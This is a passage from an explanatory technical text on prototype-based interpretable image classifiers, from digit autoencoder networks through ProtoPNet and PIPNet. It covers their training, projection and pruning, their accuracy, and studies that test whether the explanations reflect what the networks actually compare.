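| 2 (last prototype) | −1.3 | −2.7 | 2.8 | −4.8 | −4.1 |

The weights multiply distances, so a large negative weight penalizes an image for being far from a prototype. An image at a squared distance of 2 from the prototype that looks like a 0 loses about 51 from its score for class 0, while one at a squared distance of 0.1 loses only about 2.6. The network therefore works largely by elimination. An image of a 6 is far from the prototypes of the other digits, so the scores for those digits fall sharply and 6 is left with the highest score. For one test image of a 6, the three smallest distances were to the three prototypes that look like 6s, and the network gave class 6 a probability of 99.99%.

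That image was much closer to one of the 6s than to the other two, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that the network captures differences within a class. But the readout hardly uses these differences in distance, because the three 6s have nearly equal weights for class 6 (−11.12, −10.56 and −11.20). As the previous section showed, a sum like this acts as one squared distance to the average of the prototypes, so the three together give a higher class 6 score to an image midway between the styles than to a perfect match with any one of them.

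The last prototype in the table looks like a 2, but its most negative weights are for 7 and 8. Li and colleagues explain this by noting that covering the tail of this 2 makes it a 7, and joining its upper left end to its lower right end makes it an 8. They describe the prototype as shared by the three classes, because an image far from it is unlikely to be a 2, a 7 or an 8. But if the other distances stay the same, moving an image closer to this prototype raises the score for 7 more than it raises the score for 2.

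### A zero that counts against zero

García-Cuesta, Manrique and Ionescu (2025) examine this mismatch between picture and weights in *Interpretable Deep Prototype-Based Neural Networks*. They argue that prototypes can be manipulated, on purpose or by accident, while the explanation still looks sound.

An extended version of the digit network stacks four prototype layers. The first compares an image's code with 20 prototypes. A small fully connected network turns the 20 distances into a new code of 10 numbers, the second layer compares that code with its own prototypes, and so on. Only the first encoder is convolutional, so the stack shows that a prototype layer can work with a fully connected encoder.

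Drawing a deep prototype requires working backwards through the layers. A decoder estimates distances to the previous layer's prototypes, and an algorithm borrowed from satellite positioning finds the point that best fits them. These steps repeat until the first decoder can draw an image.

The stack still classified 98.05% of MNIST test digits correctly. Prototypes from the first layer decoded to clear digits, those from the second to rough outlines, and those from the third and fourth to nearly identical shapes. The decoded images from the layer that produces the final classification were therefore of little use to a reader.

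In a second experiment, García-Cuesta and colleagues copied the fourth layer's prototypes into a network with a single prototype layer, froze them, and trained only the autoencoder and the readout. Accuracy was about the same as before, and the prototypes that had looked like smudges now decoded to recognisable digits. They then repeated the experiment with frozen random vectors, expecting it to fail, but it worked about as well and again produced sharp pictures.

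The numbers in a prototype mean little by themselves. Even when the prototypes are frozen, the encoder can learn to place images around them, and the decoder can learn to turn those points into images. This is a limited problem, since the prototypes of the original digit network also start as random points, but it means that a prototype vector can't be assumed to keep its meaning when moved to another network.

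The third experiment used a simpler task, classifying each digit as zero or not zero, with equal numbers of each. A four-layer stack with four prototypes in its last layer reached 99.48% accuracy, though two of the four decoded to shapeless clouds. García-Cuesta and colleagues again moved the four prototypes into a single-layer network and froze them, and accuracy rose to 99.83%. One prototype now decoded to a clear 0, and the twelve test images closest to it were all zeros, which the network classified correctly. Yet the readout tied this prototype mostly to the class of other digits, with a share of 66%.

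That share is the softmax of a prototype's weights with their signs reversed, so it describes the weights and isn't a probability for any image. A split of 66 to 34 means the two weights differ by only about 0.66. The other three prototypes evidently outweighed this one for the nearby zeros. A reader who saw only the picture would still get the direction of its effect wrong.

In the 2017 digit network, the same calculation gives the last prototype, which looks like a 2, a share of about 60% for class 7, 30% for class 8 and 7% for class 2. Each of the other 14 prototypes has a share of more than 95% for the class it depicts. So the original network already had one misleading prototype, but the problem was much smaller than in the Madrid networks, whose weights were far less concentrated on single classes.

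Nobody in these experiments tried to deceive anyone, so they demonstrate accidental manipulation better than deliberate manipulation. They also use only MNIST. García-Cuesta and colleagues suggest training constraints that make each prototype's picture agree with its weights, or tools that search for contradictions between them after training. With 15 prototypes, printing the weights next to the pictures would already reveal most of these contradictions.

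### Matrix LVQ on the code

Another way to prevent such contradictions is to give each prototype a fixed class and assign each input the class of its nearest prototype. Veen, Hadjichristodoulou and Biehl did this in *Interpreting Hybrid AI through Autodecoded Latent Space Entities* (2024) by applying generalized matrix LVQ to an autoencoder's code. They first trained the autoencoder only to reconstruct images, then fitted the classifier to its codes. The decoder turns the resulting prototypes into images.

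Hadjichristodoulou (2024), in *Dimensionality Reduction and Classification in High-Dimensional Data*, writes the distance that this classifier learns as

d(z, p) = (z − p)ᵀ Λ (z − p)

where Λ, called the relevance matrix, is the product ΩᵀΩ of the matrix from the previous section. It usually starts as the identity matrix, which gives the ordinary squared distance. If training changed Λ to weigh the first coordinate by 0.9 and the second by 0.1, the activations (1, 2) would be at a distance of 0.1 from the prototype (1, 1) and 8.1 from (4, 2).

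With one prototype per class and a code of only five numbers, the method of Veen and colleagues separated handwritten 0s from 1s with 99.5% accuracy and 2s from 3s with 94.9%. They did not try to tune it. The network of Li and colleagues came close to 99.5% on all ten digits at once, but it used a longer code and its encoder was trained to classify.

Another experiment grouped digits, so that 0 and 1 formed one class and 2 and 3 the other. With one prototype per class, each prototype decoded to a superposition of the two digits in its class. With two per class, each digit got its own prototype, although the training labels identified only the groups. Accuracy rose only from 91.5% to 92.9%, so a prototype can be adequate for classification even if it doesn't resemble any member of its class.

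The learned distance introduces a new mismatch between a prototype's picture and how the classifier uses the prototype, because the decoder doesn't use Λ. If Λ gives a direction no weight, moving a prototype in that direction changes its picture but none of its distances. Someone looking at the picture can't tell which details affect the classification.

Veen and colleagues address this by also decoding the direction that Λ weighs most heavily. They compare the result with the pixel-by-pixel difference between the two decoded prototypes. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the similarity was 0.965 for 0 against 1 but only 0.539 for 4 against 5. But the decoder was trained to turn points in latent space into images, and the same step can change the image differently depending on where it starts, so a decoded direction is at best a rough guide.

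*Autoencoders versus PCA for feature extraction in FDG PET scans* (Veen, Lövdal and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to brain scans that show how much sugar each region consumes. The task was to tell healthy people from patients with Alzheimer's disease, Parkinson's disease or dementia with Lewy bodies. Each scan has about 900,000 values, which the encoder reduced to 59. The classification data consisted of 196 scans, only 23 of them from patients with dementia with Lewy bodies.

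The baseline was principal component analysis (PCA), which compresses data by keeping the straight-line directions along which they vary most. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for the four groups, was 72% with the better of two autoencoders and 61% with PCA. Results varied by 7 to 9 points between splits of the data, so the autoencoder probably has an advantage, but its size is uncertain. The decoded prototypes closely resembled the patterns of raised and lowered sugar use that earlier research had found for each disease.

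PCA's codes were worse for diagnosis than those of the autoencoder used in the most accurate classifier, but they reconstructed the scans more faithfully. On a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect copy, PCA scored 0.99 and the autoencoder 0.84.

### Photographs

A decoder can redraw a centred grey digit from 40 numbers, but a photograph of a dog also contains a pose, a coat and a background. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), three of whom had designed the 2017 network, report in *This Looks Like That* that its decoder fails to produce realistic prototypes when trained on natural images.

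One response is to use a better autoencoder. *ProtoVAE* (Gautam, Boubekki and colleagues, 2022) uses a variational autoencoder, whose encoder outputs the centre and width of a distribution of possible codes instead of a single code. The decoder has to rebuild the image from a random sample of this distribution, so it also learns to decode points between the training codes. An extra loss pulls these distributions towards the prototypes of the image's class, and another keeps a class's prototypes from collapsing into one.

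On the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, the network reached 84.6% accuracy, compared with 83.9% for the same encoder with an ordinary linear classifier. The decoded prototypes were still blurry. Gautam and colleagues regard the blur as an accurate picture of the average of many similar images, and using more prototypes can reduce it. They also concede that these explanations "can only be as good as the decoder".

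Blanchard, Ducottet and colleagues (2026), in *ProtoGMVAE*, found a more serious problem when they trained ProtoVAE to separate odd from even digits with 20 prototypes. A few prototypes were the nearest ones for almost all the test images. The rest lay in regions with hardly any data, and most of them decoded to abstract shapes. Some prototypes that were close together in latent space decoded to very different images.

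Their own network models the training codes as overlapping clusters and uses the centre of each cluster as a prototype. The readout receives the probability that the image belongs to each cluster, instead of its distance from each prototype. In the odd-even test, the prototypes covered all ten digits and decoded into clear images. On Fashion-MNIST, the average squared pixel difference between an image and its best-matching decoded prototype was 0.0023, compared with 0.0076 for ProtoVAE.

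Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was lower, though, at 82.0% compared with 84.6% for ProtoVAE. Blanchard and colleagues explain that their latent space groups images by appearance, which makes it harder to separate classes that look alike. A code that lets the decoder reconstruct images well places a white dog near a white cat, which makes it harder for the classifier to tell them apart.

Chen and colleagues avoided this conflict by dropping the decoder and showing pieces of real training images instead.

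## Prototypical parts in a convolutional image classifier

Chen and colleagues' prototypical part network, ProtoPNet, identifies a bird by matching small regions of a photograph with regions of training photographs, for instance a head with the head of a known woodpecker. Chen (2020), in *Interpretability by Design*, points out that people explain such judgements in the same way. They call a bird a sparrow because its head looks like a sparrow's, while a rule about pixel values would mean little to them.

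Some older image classifiers also compared images with typical patches, known as visual words. They used a fixed formula to describe each patch and learned the visual words separately from the final classifier. ProtoPNet learns the features and the prototypes together. It needs only a species label for each training image, so nobody has to mark the birds' heads and wings.

### From photograph to class

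Chen and colleagues tested the network mainly on CUB, a benchmark of 200 bird species. They cropped each photograph to the bird and resized it to 224 by 224 pixels. The encoder consists of the convolutional layers of a standard classifier, such as VGG-19 or ResNet-34, pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Two more convolutional layers then recombine the activations at each position. The last one ends with a sigmoid, so all activations lie between 0 and 1, as in the digit network.

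The encoder outputs a 7 by 7 grid with a vector of 128, 256 or 512 activations at each position. Each of the 49 patch vectors corresponds roughly to a 32 by 32 pixel square. A prototype has as many coordinates as one patch vector, so it represents part of a bird. There are ten prototypes for each species, or 2,000 in all. The prototype layer computes the squared distance from every prototype to every patch, or 98,000 distances per photograph.

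The layer then converts each squared distance d into a similarity score:

s = log(1 + 1/(d + ε))

Here log is the natural logarithm, and ε is a tiny constant that keeps the score finite when d is zero. For example, suppose the grid has four positions, each vector has two coordinates, and classes A and B have one prototype each, at (0.9, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.8).

| Patch | Activations | Squared distance to A | Score for A | Squared distance to B | Score for B |
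|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | (0.1, 0.8) | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.16 | 1.98 |
| Top right | (0.8, 0.3) | 0.02 | 3.93 | 0.34 | 1.37 |
| Bottom left | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | 1.61 | 0.09 | 2.49 |
| Bottom right | (0.9, 0.9) | 0.49 | 1.11 | 0.17 | 1.93 |

For A's prototype and the top right patch, d = 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, and the score is log(1 + 50) = 3.93. The network keeps only the highest score for each prototype, so A's prototype gets 3.93 and B's gets 2.49. A head therefore counts the same wherever it appears in the photograph, and a second patch that looks like the head does not add to the score.

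The logarithm gives very close matches high scores. When d is already small, dividing it by ten adds about 2.3 to the score, while any distant patch scores close to zero. The digit network, by contrast, relied mostly on large distances. The logarithm and the maximum are also nonlinear, so the earlier equivalence between a prototype layer and a fully connected layer no longer holds.

The readout multiplies the 2,000 scores by learned weights and adds them up to get 200 logits. For one photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow, a prototype for the head of that species scored 3.954, and one for the head of a Brewer's sparrow scored 1.447. The logit for clay-coloured sparrow was 27.895, compared with 5.662 for cardinal.

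This architecture guarantees that the logits are weighted sums of similarities to prototypes. *This looks like what?* (2025), a review of such networks, lists this among the reasons for considering ProtoPNet interpretable, along with the prototypes standing for meaningful parts of the data. The architecture doesn't guarantee the second property, which depends on training. Training has three stages: learning the encoder and prototypes, projecting the prototypes onto real patches, and refitting the readout.

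### Learning the encoder and prototypes

Each prototype belongs to one species from the start. The readout gives it a weight of 1 for that species and −0.5 for every other species, and these weights stay fixed while gradient descent adjusts the encoder and the prototypes. The loss is

cross-entropy + λ₁ · cluster cost + λ₂ · separation cost

where the two costs are

cluster cost = (1/n) Σᵢ (smallest ‖z̃ − pⱼ‖² over patches z̃ of image i and prototypes pⱼ of its own class)

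separation cost = −(1/n) Σᵢ (smallest ‖z̃ − pⱼ‖² over patches z̃ of image i and prototypes pⱼ of all other classes)

The cluster cost pulls at least one patch of each image towards a prototype of its own species, and the separation cost pushes all the image's patches away from the prototypes of other species. If the four patches in the table come from an image of class A, that image contributes 0.02 to the cluster cost and −0.09 to the separation cost. The 2018 version of the paper set λ₁ to 1 and λ₂ to 0.1 for images of this size.

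The cluster cost resembles the digit network's R₂, which gave every image a nearby prototype. ProtoPNet has no counterpart to R₁, which kept every prototype near a training example, because projection later moves each prototype exactly onto one.

Holding the readout weights fixed at this stage keeps each prototype tied to its species. If they could change, the network might learn to use a prototype of one species as evidence for another, much as the digit network used a picture of a 2 mostly as evidence for class 7.

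Chen and colleagues give the negative weights a further purpose. If a patch of a sparrow comes too close to a woodpecker prototype, the weight of −0.5 lowers the sparrow logit and raises the loss, so the encoder should learn to keep the two apart. In fact, the softmax already has this effect without any negative weights. Let S be the sum of the scores for one class's prototypes and T the sum for all prototypes. The logit for that class is

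S − 0.5(T − S) = 1.5S − 0.5T

The term 0.5T is the same for every class, so it cancels in the softmax. Weights of 1 and −0.5 therefore give the same probabilities as weights of 1.5 and 0. In the small example, the logits are 2.68 for A and 0.53 for B. The gap of 2.16 is 1.5 times the gap between the two scores.

CUB has only about 30 training photographs per species. Chen and colleagues increased this to about 1,200 by rotating, skewing, distorting and flipping the photographs. In the 2018 version, they trained only the prototypes and the two added layers for the first five passes through these images. They then trained the encoder's other layers as well, with a learning rate 30 times lower than the rest. This schedule presumably protected the features learned from ImageNet while the prototypes were still far from useful positions.

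### Projecting the prototypes

After gradient descent, a prototype usually does not exactly match the latent vector of any real patch. Projection replaces it with the nearest patch vector from the training images of its own species. In the small example, if the top right patch is the nearest training patch to A's prototype, the prototype moves from (0.9, 0.2) to (0.8, 0.3).

The search covers only photographs of the prototype's own species, so that a sparrow prototype does not become part of a woodpecker. *ProtoPNet*, the code published by Chen, Li and colleagues, searches the original photographs rather than the distorted copies. Each species has about 30 photographs with 49 patches each, so a prototype has about 1,470 candidates.

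This ties the prototype to an image more closely than a decoder does. The prototype is now the encoder's output for a particular position in a particular photograph, so the network compares images of new birds with that vector.

Projection has to come after gradient descent, because any later change to the encoder would move the patch's vector away from the prototype. Training can repeat the stages, as long as a projection follows the last change to the encoder.

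Two prototypes of a species sometimes correspond to the same patch. In one example, two of the prototypes for the common tern were identical, each with a weight of 1.323. Chen and colleagues treat such a pair as a single prototype with a weight of 2.646. This leaves the logits unchanged, but a species can then have fewer than ten distinct parts.

### Refitting the readout

The last stage freezes the encoder and the prototypes and adjusts only the readout weights. It minimises the cross-entropy plus a penalty:

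cross-entropy + λ Σ |weight|, summed over every pair of a prototype and a class it does not belong to

Of the 400,000 weights, 398,000 link a prototype to a class other than its own. The penalty pushes these from −0.5 towards zero. If they reach zero, a person can check a species' score from its ten prototypes without looking at the other 1,990. The penalty also reduces reasoning by elimination, in which the network assigns a bird to one species because it doesn't look like another.

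The penalty need not reduce accuracy much. By the equation above, setting all the negative weights to zero and raising the others to 1.5 would leave every probability unchanged. Refitting can then improve on that starting point by giving more weight to the more useful prototypes.

This stage comes after projection because projection changes the scores, and the readout should fit the scores the finished network will produce. With those scores fixed, fitting the readout is a convex problem, so training cannot get stuck in a suboptimal local minimum.

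### Does projection change the predictions?

Projection moves the prototypes without regard to accuracy, so it could change the predicted class of some images. Chen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, it does not change the prediction for an image that the network classified correctly before projection. Each prototype's best-matching patch in the image must stay the same after projection, and each prototype may move only a limited fraction of its distance to that patch. The limit depends on a number δ between 0 and 1, and is about 5% when δ is 0.1. The prototypes of the correct class must also start less than 1 away from their patches, and the readout weights must be 1 for a prototype's own class and 0 for the others.

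If there are m′ prototypes per class, the correct logit can then fall by at most

Δ = m′ log((1 + δ)(2 − δ))

and no other logit can rise by more than Δ. The predicted class therefore stays the same if the highest logit leads the second highest by at least 2Δ.

The theorem requires extreme confidence, although Chen and colleagues say that it covers images the network classified correctly "with some confidence". The product (1 + δ)(2 − δ) lies between 2 and 2.25 for every allowed δ, so Δ is always at least m′ log 2. With ten prototypes per class, the lead must be at least 14 to 16, depending on δ. A lead of 14 corresponds to odds of about a million to one between the top two classes. The first-stage weights of 1 and −0.5 make every gap 1.5 times as large, so the required lead for the network as trained is about 21 to 24.

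The bound stays this high even when the prototypes barely move, which shows that the proof is loose. If a prototype moves by 5% of its distance to a patch, the squared distance changes by about 10% and the score by about 0.1. Ten prototypes can then change a logit by about 1, so a lead of about 2 would be enough, whereas the theorem requires 14.7 for the same δ of 0.1.

The limit on movement is a more serious restriction. It is a fraction of the distance between prototype and patch, so it is strictest for the images that match best. The training image that supplies the new prototype always breaks the limit, because the prototype moves the whole way to its patch, but that image's score can only improve. If a new photograph has a patch equally close to the old prototype but on the opposite side, the move doubles the distance to that patch, and the photograph's score falls by up to 1.4.

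Chen and colleagues rely on the cluster cost to keep the moves small. But for each image, this cost counts only the nearest prototype of the correct species. A prototype that is never the nearest is unaffected by it and depends on the cross-entropy loss to draw it towards real patches. The theorem is better read as a reason to expect little change from short moves than as a guarantee for a typical photograph.

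### Drawing a prototype

To show a prototype, Chen and colleagues run its source photograph through the network and take the 7 by 7 grid of similarity scores for that prototype. They enlarge this grid to the size of the photograph, smoothly filling in the values between positions, and find the 5% of pixels with the highest values. The smallest rectangle containing all these pixels is the picture of the prototype.

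The method is the same for a new photograph. The enlarged grid becomes a heatmap, and a rectangle marks the region that matched the prototype. The explanation shows this region next to the prototype's picture, with the score between them.

The 5% cutoff largely determines the rectangle's size. In a 224 by 224 pixel photograph, 5% is about 2,500 pixels, or a 50 by 50 square, so the rectangle can't be much smaller than that, even if the encoder responded only to the bird's eye. The rectangle's position is also questionable. Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023) call such heatmaps misleading in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*.

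### A red-bellied woodpecker

In one example from the 2019 paper, the network correctly identified a red-bellied woodpecker in a photograph. The paper shows the red-cockaded woodpecker as the runner-up. The table gives the three prototypes displayed for each species.

| Species | Prototype | Similarity score | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-bellied | Head | 6.499 | 1.180 | 7.669 |
| Red-bellied | Wing | 4.392 | 1.127 | 4.950 |
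| Red-bellied | Third prototype | 3.890 | 1.108 | 4.310 |
| Red-cockaded | First prototype | 2.452 | 1.046 | 2.565 |
| Red-cockaded | Second prototype | 2.125 | 1.091 | 2.318 |
| Red-cockaded | Third prototype | 1.945 | 1.069 | 2.079 |

The totals, including prototypes not shown, are 32.736 for red-bellied and 16.886 for red-cockaded. The displayed weights are all close to 1, so each displayed prototype's similarity score is close to its contribution to the total. This avoids the problem in PIPNet, where a weaker match could count for more because it had a larger weight.

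Solving the formula for the squared distance between each part and its prototype gives about 0.0015 for the head and 0.0125 for the wing. The wing's squared distance is about eight times the head's, but its score is still two thirds of the head's.

The three prototypes displayed for the red-bellied woodpecker supply 16.9 of its 32.7 points, so readers can't check the result from these three rows alone. Its 15.9-point lead over the red-cockaded woodpecker gives odds of more than seven million to one, but a lead of this size would only just reach the range that the projection theorem requires. Many identifications have much smaller leads.

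In a closer case from the 2018 version, the network mistook a Wilson's warbler for a prothonotary warbler, by 18.698 points to 15.979. Both the head and the wing raised the prothonotary score. The head matched a prothonotary prototype better than it matched the Wilson's warbler heads, and the wing resembled two other prothonotary prototypes. A bird expert could judge from these pictures whether the resemblance is reasonable, but could not tell which feature of the head the encoder responded to.

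Chen and colleagues also searched the training and test images for the patches closest to individual prototypes. One prototype's nearest patches were all heads of black-footed albatrosses, and another's were all yellow wing stripes of golden-winged warblers. They report that the patches nearest a prototype generally show the same part and mostly come from the right species. These examples suggest that the encoder groups similar parts together, although Chen and colleagues judged the similarity by eye rather than measuring it.

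Similar species can also share parts. In the 2018 version, one of the three prototypes closest to a cardinal was the red body of a summer tanager. The wing of a yellow-bellied flycatcher was close to wing prototypes from two vireos and another flycatcher. A single match can therefore look reasonable and still point to the wrong species, which is one reason to add up evidence from several parts.

### Accuracy in 2019

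Chen and colleagues compared ProtoPNet with ordinary classifiers that used the same encoders and the same cropped and augmented training images. The figures are averages over three runs on CUB.

| Encoder | ProtoPNet | Ordinary classifier | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 76.1% | 74.6% | +1.5 |
| VGG-19 | 78.0% | 75.1% | +2.9 |
| ResNet-34 | 79.2% | 82.3% | −3.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.0% | 81.5% | −3.5 |
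| DenseNet-121 | 80.2% | 80.5% | −0.3 |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.1% | 82.2% | −2.1 |

Adding prototypes improved accuracy with both VGG encoders and lowered it by up to 3.5 points with the others. The VGG baselines were also the weakest, so the gains may be due more to the weak baselines than to the prototypes. The best single ProtoPNet scored 2.1 points below the best ordinary classifier, a moderate loss on a much harder task than digit classification, where the prototype layer made almost no difference.

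Adding the logits of several ProtoPNets raises accuracy and keeps the same form of explanation, but makes it longer. A combination of three networks, with VGG-19, ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 encoders, has 30 prototypes per species instead of ten. It reached 84.8% accuracy, close to the 85.1% of B-CNN, a strong classifier of the time without built-in explanations. Ordinary networks usually improve when combined too, so this result does not show that prototypes can be used without losing accuracy.

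Cropping made the task easier. On full photographs, three individual ProtoPNets scored between 72.7% and 75.7%, and the three combined scored 80.8%. Some other models scored higher on full photographs, including MA-CNN at 86.5%. MA-CNN can highlight the parts of a bird that it uses, but it doesn't show a training example that each part resembles.

The second dataset, Stanford Cars, contains photographs of 196 car models. Individual ProtoPNets stayed within 3 points of their baselines, and a combination of three reached 91.4% accuracy, compared with 91.3% for B-CNN and 92.8% for MA-CNN. Cars and birds have different parts, so this result suggests that the method does not depend on features specific to bird photographs.

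Later prototype networks have surpassed all these figures, which may also be slightly too high. Carmichael and colleagues monitored their own training with a separate validation set instead of the test images, because choosing the version of a network that does best on the test images inflates the final score.

### Removing background prototypes

Some prototypes end up on leaves, sky or water. In one example from the 2018 version, the prototypes nearest to a downy woodpecker were patches of green background from photographs of a bay-breasted warbler and a ruby-throated hummingbird. Such prototypes can still help with classification because, as Chen and colleagues note, green surroundings suggest a woodland bird rather than a seabird. But many species live in the woods, and few people would accept a patch of leaves as a reason for calling a bird a woodpecker.

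*Learning Support and Trivial Prototypes for Interpretable Image Classification* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) attributes part of the problem to the training losses. Together, the cluster and separation losses favour prototypes far from the boundary between classes. Neither loss requires a prototype to be on the bird, so some can end up on the background.

Chen and colleagues noticed that the training patches nearest to a background prototype usually come from a mixture of species. They use this pattern to remove such prototypes automatically, a step called pruning. Pruning finds the six training patches nearest to each prototype and removes the prototype if fewer than three belong to its own species. This happens after projection, and refitting the readout afterwards lets the remaining prototypes make up for those removed.

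Wang and colleagues measured the effect of pruning on a ProtoPNet with a VGG-19 encoder, trained on the cropped birds. Pruning removed 666 prototypes, a third of the usual 2,000. Accuracy fell from 78.2% to 74.4%, but refitting the readout weights on the remaining prototypes brought it back to 78.0%. The network had clearly been using the removed prototypes, but it could classify almost as accurately without them.

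The pruning rule checks whether a prototype is specific to one species, not whether it shows a bird. A patch of open sea could pass if it appears often in photographs of one albatross species and rarely in those of other birds, while a wing could fail if several flycatchers share its pattern. Pruning shortens the score sheets and leaves prototypes that are more specific to their species, but a person still has to look at them to find out what they show.

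## Tests of the explanations

An explanation that shows two sparrows' heads side by side can look convincing even if the network did not compare heads. Researchers have therefore tested prototype explanations by altering the images, checking matches against labelled body parts, proving which class the displayed scores imply, and showing the explanations to people. Nearly all of these tests use image classifiers, most often ProtoPNet on the CUB bird dataset, so the results may not apply to patient records, agents or text.

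### Similarity in latent space and to the eye

ProtoPNet's explanations depend on patches with similar activations also looking alike, but its training doesn't require this. The encoder can use any feature that brings sparrow photographs close to a sparrow prototype, including features people don't notice.

Training can also push apart patches that look the same. *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* (Huang, Xue and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a wing prototype for the chipping sparrow. The field sparrow has almost the same wing, but a high score on it would count towards the wrong species, so the network has to learn to treat the two wings as different.

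Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) showed in *This Looks Like That... Does It?* that ProtoPNet can score image regions as similar when people see no resemblance, a mismatch they called a semantic gap. In one experiment, they made small, deliberately chosen changes to a photograph so that a prototype of a bird's head matched the bird's belly. In a second, they used JPEG compression, which discards fine detail that people rarely miss, and the similarity scores changed enough to produce matches that made no sense to a person.

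Their remedy was to include such changes in training so that the encoder learns to ignore them, but this works only for changes that someone anticipated. The compression result is the more worrying of the two because ordinary photographs are compressed to different degrees even when nobody is trying to fool the network.

Even a stable match can be ambiguous. If a prototype shows a pelican's head, the network may be responding to the white neck, the orange beak or the beak's shape. In *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020) separated these possibilities by weakening one visual characteristic at a time and measuring how far the similarity score fell.

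| Characteristic | Change to the photograph |
|---|---|
| Contrast | Blend it with a uniform grey |
| Saturation | Blend it with its own black-and-white copy |
| Hue | Shift all the colours |
| Shape | Warp it along a sine wave |
| Texture | Smooth away fine detail with a noise filter |

The strength of each of the five changes was adjusted so that they all moved the activations by the same average distance. Otherwise, hue might have seemed important only because the hue change was stronger than the others.

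The importance of a characteristic for one image is the original score minus the score at the same patch after the characteristic is changed. For example, if changing the hue lowers a score from 5.0 to 3.2, hue has an importance of 1.8. To describe a prototype in general, Nauta and colleagues average these differences over the training images, weighting each image by its original score so that images without the part don't make every characteristic look unimportant. If a second image scores only 0.5 and its score doesn't change, the plain average for hue is 0.9, but the weighted average is (5.0 × 1.8 + 0.5 × 0) / 5.5, or about 1.6.

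One study measured how much contrast, saturation, hue, shape and texture mattered to each of the 2,000 prototypes of a ProtoPNet with 78.3% accuracy on CUB. Contrast and saturation had moderate effects for all the prototypes. The importance of the other three varied much more between prototypes, and hue varied the most.

Some prototypes matched images on features other than those their pictures suggest. For one that shows red webbed feet, hue mattered far more than shape, and its closest matches among other species had red feet that were not webbed. Another shows a red eye but matched dark-eyed birds with light and dark stripes around the eye. A patch of a green spotted catbird matched a bird of another colour because of its dotted texture.

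These examples are convincing because the nearest matches agree with the importance scores. The statistical check is less convincing. Nauta and colleagues compared the scores from training images with those from test images and reported tiny p-values as evidence of no significant difference, but tiny p-values in such a test normally indicate a significant difference. They also acknowledge that the five changes overlap, since smoothing away texture can slightly alter shape.

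### PIPNet's answer

In 2023, Nauta and colleagues introduced PIPNet, which is designed to narrow the semantic gap during training. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, 2025) describes PIPNet's design and compares it with ProtoPNet.

PIPNet's encoder outputs a grid of activation vectors, as in ProtoPNet, but each coordinate of these vectors acts as a prototype, so there are no separate prototype vectors to project. A softmax at every position turns the activations into shares that add up to 1, so that each patch belongs mostly to one prototype. A prototype's score is its highest share anywhere in the image. The training patches with the highest shares for a prototype are displayed to show what it stands for.

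Training starts without class labels. The network receives two altered views of the same image, with different colours or brightness for instance, and an alignment loss rewards it for assigning corresponding patches to the same prototype. The loss for a patch is the negative logarithm of the dot product of its two lists of shares. Suppose there are two prototypes:

| Shares in the first view | Shares in the second view | Dot product | Loss |
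|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.18 | 1.71 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.69 |

In the last row, the patch's prototype assignments are identical in both views, but the loss is still high because the patch is split between two prototypes. The loss reaches zero only when the patch is assigned entirely to the same prototype in both views.

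The network could also reduce the first loss to zero by assigning every patch of every image to a single prototype. A second loss, the tanh loss, prevents this by penalising any prototype that doesn't appear somewhere in each batch of training images.

The next stage adds the class labels and trains the whole network, including the readout. All readout weights must be zero or positive, so a prototype can be evidence for a class but never against it. PIPNet also pushes most weights toward exactly zero. During training, it replaces each class score o with log(o² + 1), which flattens out as o grows. Raising the correct class's o from 10 to 11 adds only 0.19 to the transformed score, while lowering a wrong class's o from 2 to 1 subtracts 0.92. Training therefore favors removing a prototype's weak links to wrong classes.

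Schlinge and colleagues tested how stable the prototypes are by slightly changing each image's brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, and adding noise, compression and blur, all together. PIPNet's prototypes changed the least in both location and score. Training for all the networks included images with altered colours, so PIPNet's advantage probably comes from its alignment loss and not just from more varied training images.

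PIPNet's explanations are shorter than ProtoPNet's. On CUB, an average of 1,348 of ProtoPNet's 2,000 prototypes scored at least a tenth of the highest prototype score in each image, compared with 68 for PIPNet. Accuracy was 74.0% for PIPNet and 70.2% for ProtoPNet. Both accuracies are well below those originally reported because Schlinge and colleagues trained all the networks under the same conditions instead of the best conditions for each.

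The alignment loss trains the encoder to treat a patch as the same when its colours shift slightly, but not to treat the wings of two different birds as alike or to distinguish a wing from a leaf. In the comparison, PIPNet's displayed regions covered more background than ProtoPNet's. The match between a new image and the nearest training patch was often hard to understand, even when each picture seemed clear by itself. Unequal readout weights can also mislead, as they did with the fish crow.

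### Did the highlighted region produce the score?

ProtoPNet's enlarged heatmap places each score from the 7 by 7 grid over a square of 32 by 32 pixels, but the score depends on a much larger area of the image.

The area grows with every layer. A vector computed by one 3 by 3 convolution depends on a square 3 pixels wide, and after two such convolutions the square is 5 pixels wide. Whenever the network halves the grid, each later convolution reaches twice as far in the original image. For VGG-16, one of ProtoPNet's encoders, adding up these steps gives the following widths:

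| Position in VGG-16 | Grid | Pixels between neighbouring positions | Width of the area behind each vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| After block 1 | 112 × 112 | 2 | 6 pixels |
| After block 2 | 56 × 56 | 4 | 16 pixels |
| After block 3 | 28 × 28 | 8 | 44 pixels |
| After block 4 | 14 × 14 | 16 | 100 pixels |
| After block 5 | 7 × 7 | 32 | 212 pixels |

The photograph is only 224 pixels wide, so a vector near the centre of the final grid depends on nearly all of it. Pixels in the middle of the area a vector depends on usually have more influence than those at the edge, which is why the heatmaps often look plausible. But a high score over a bird's head could still depend on the branch below it.

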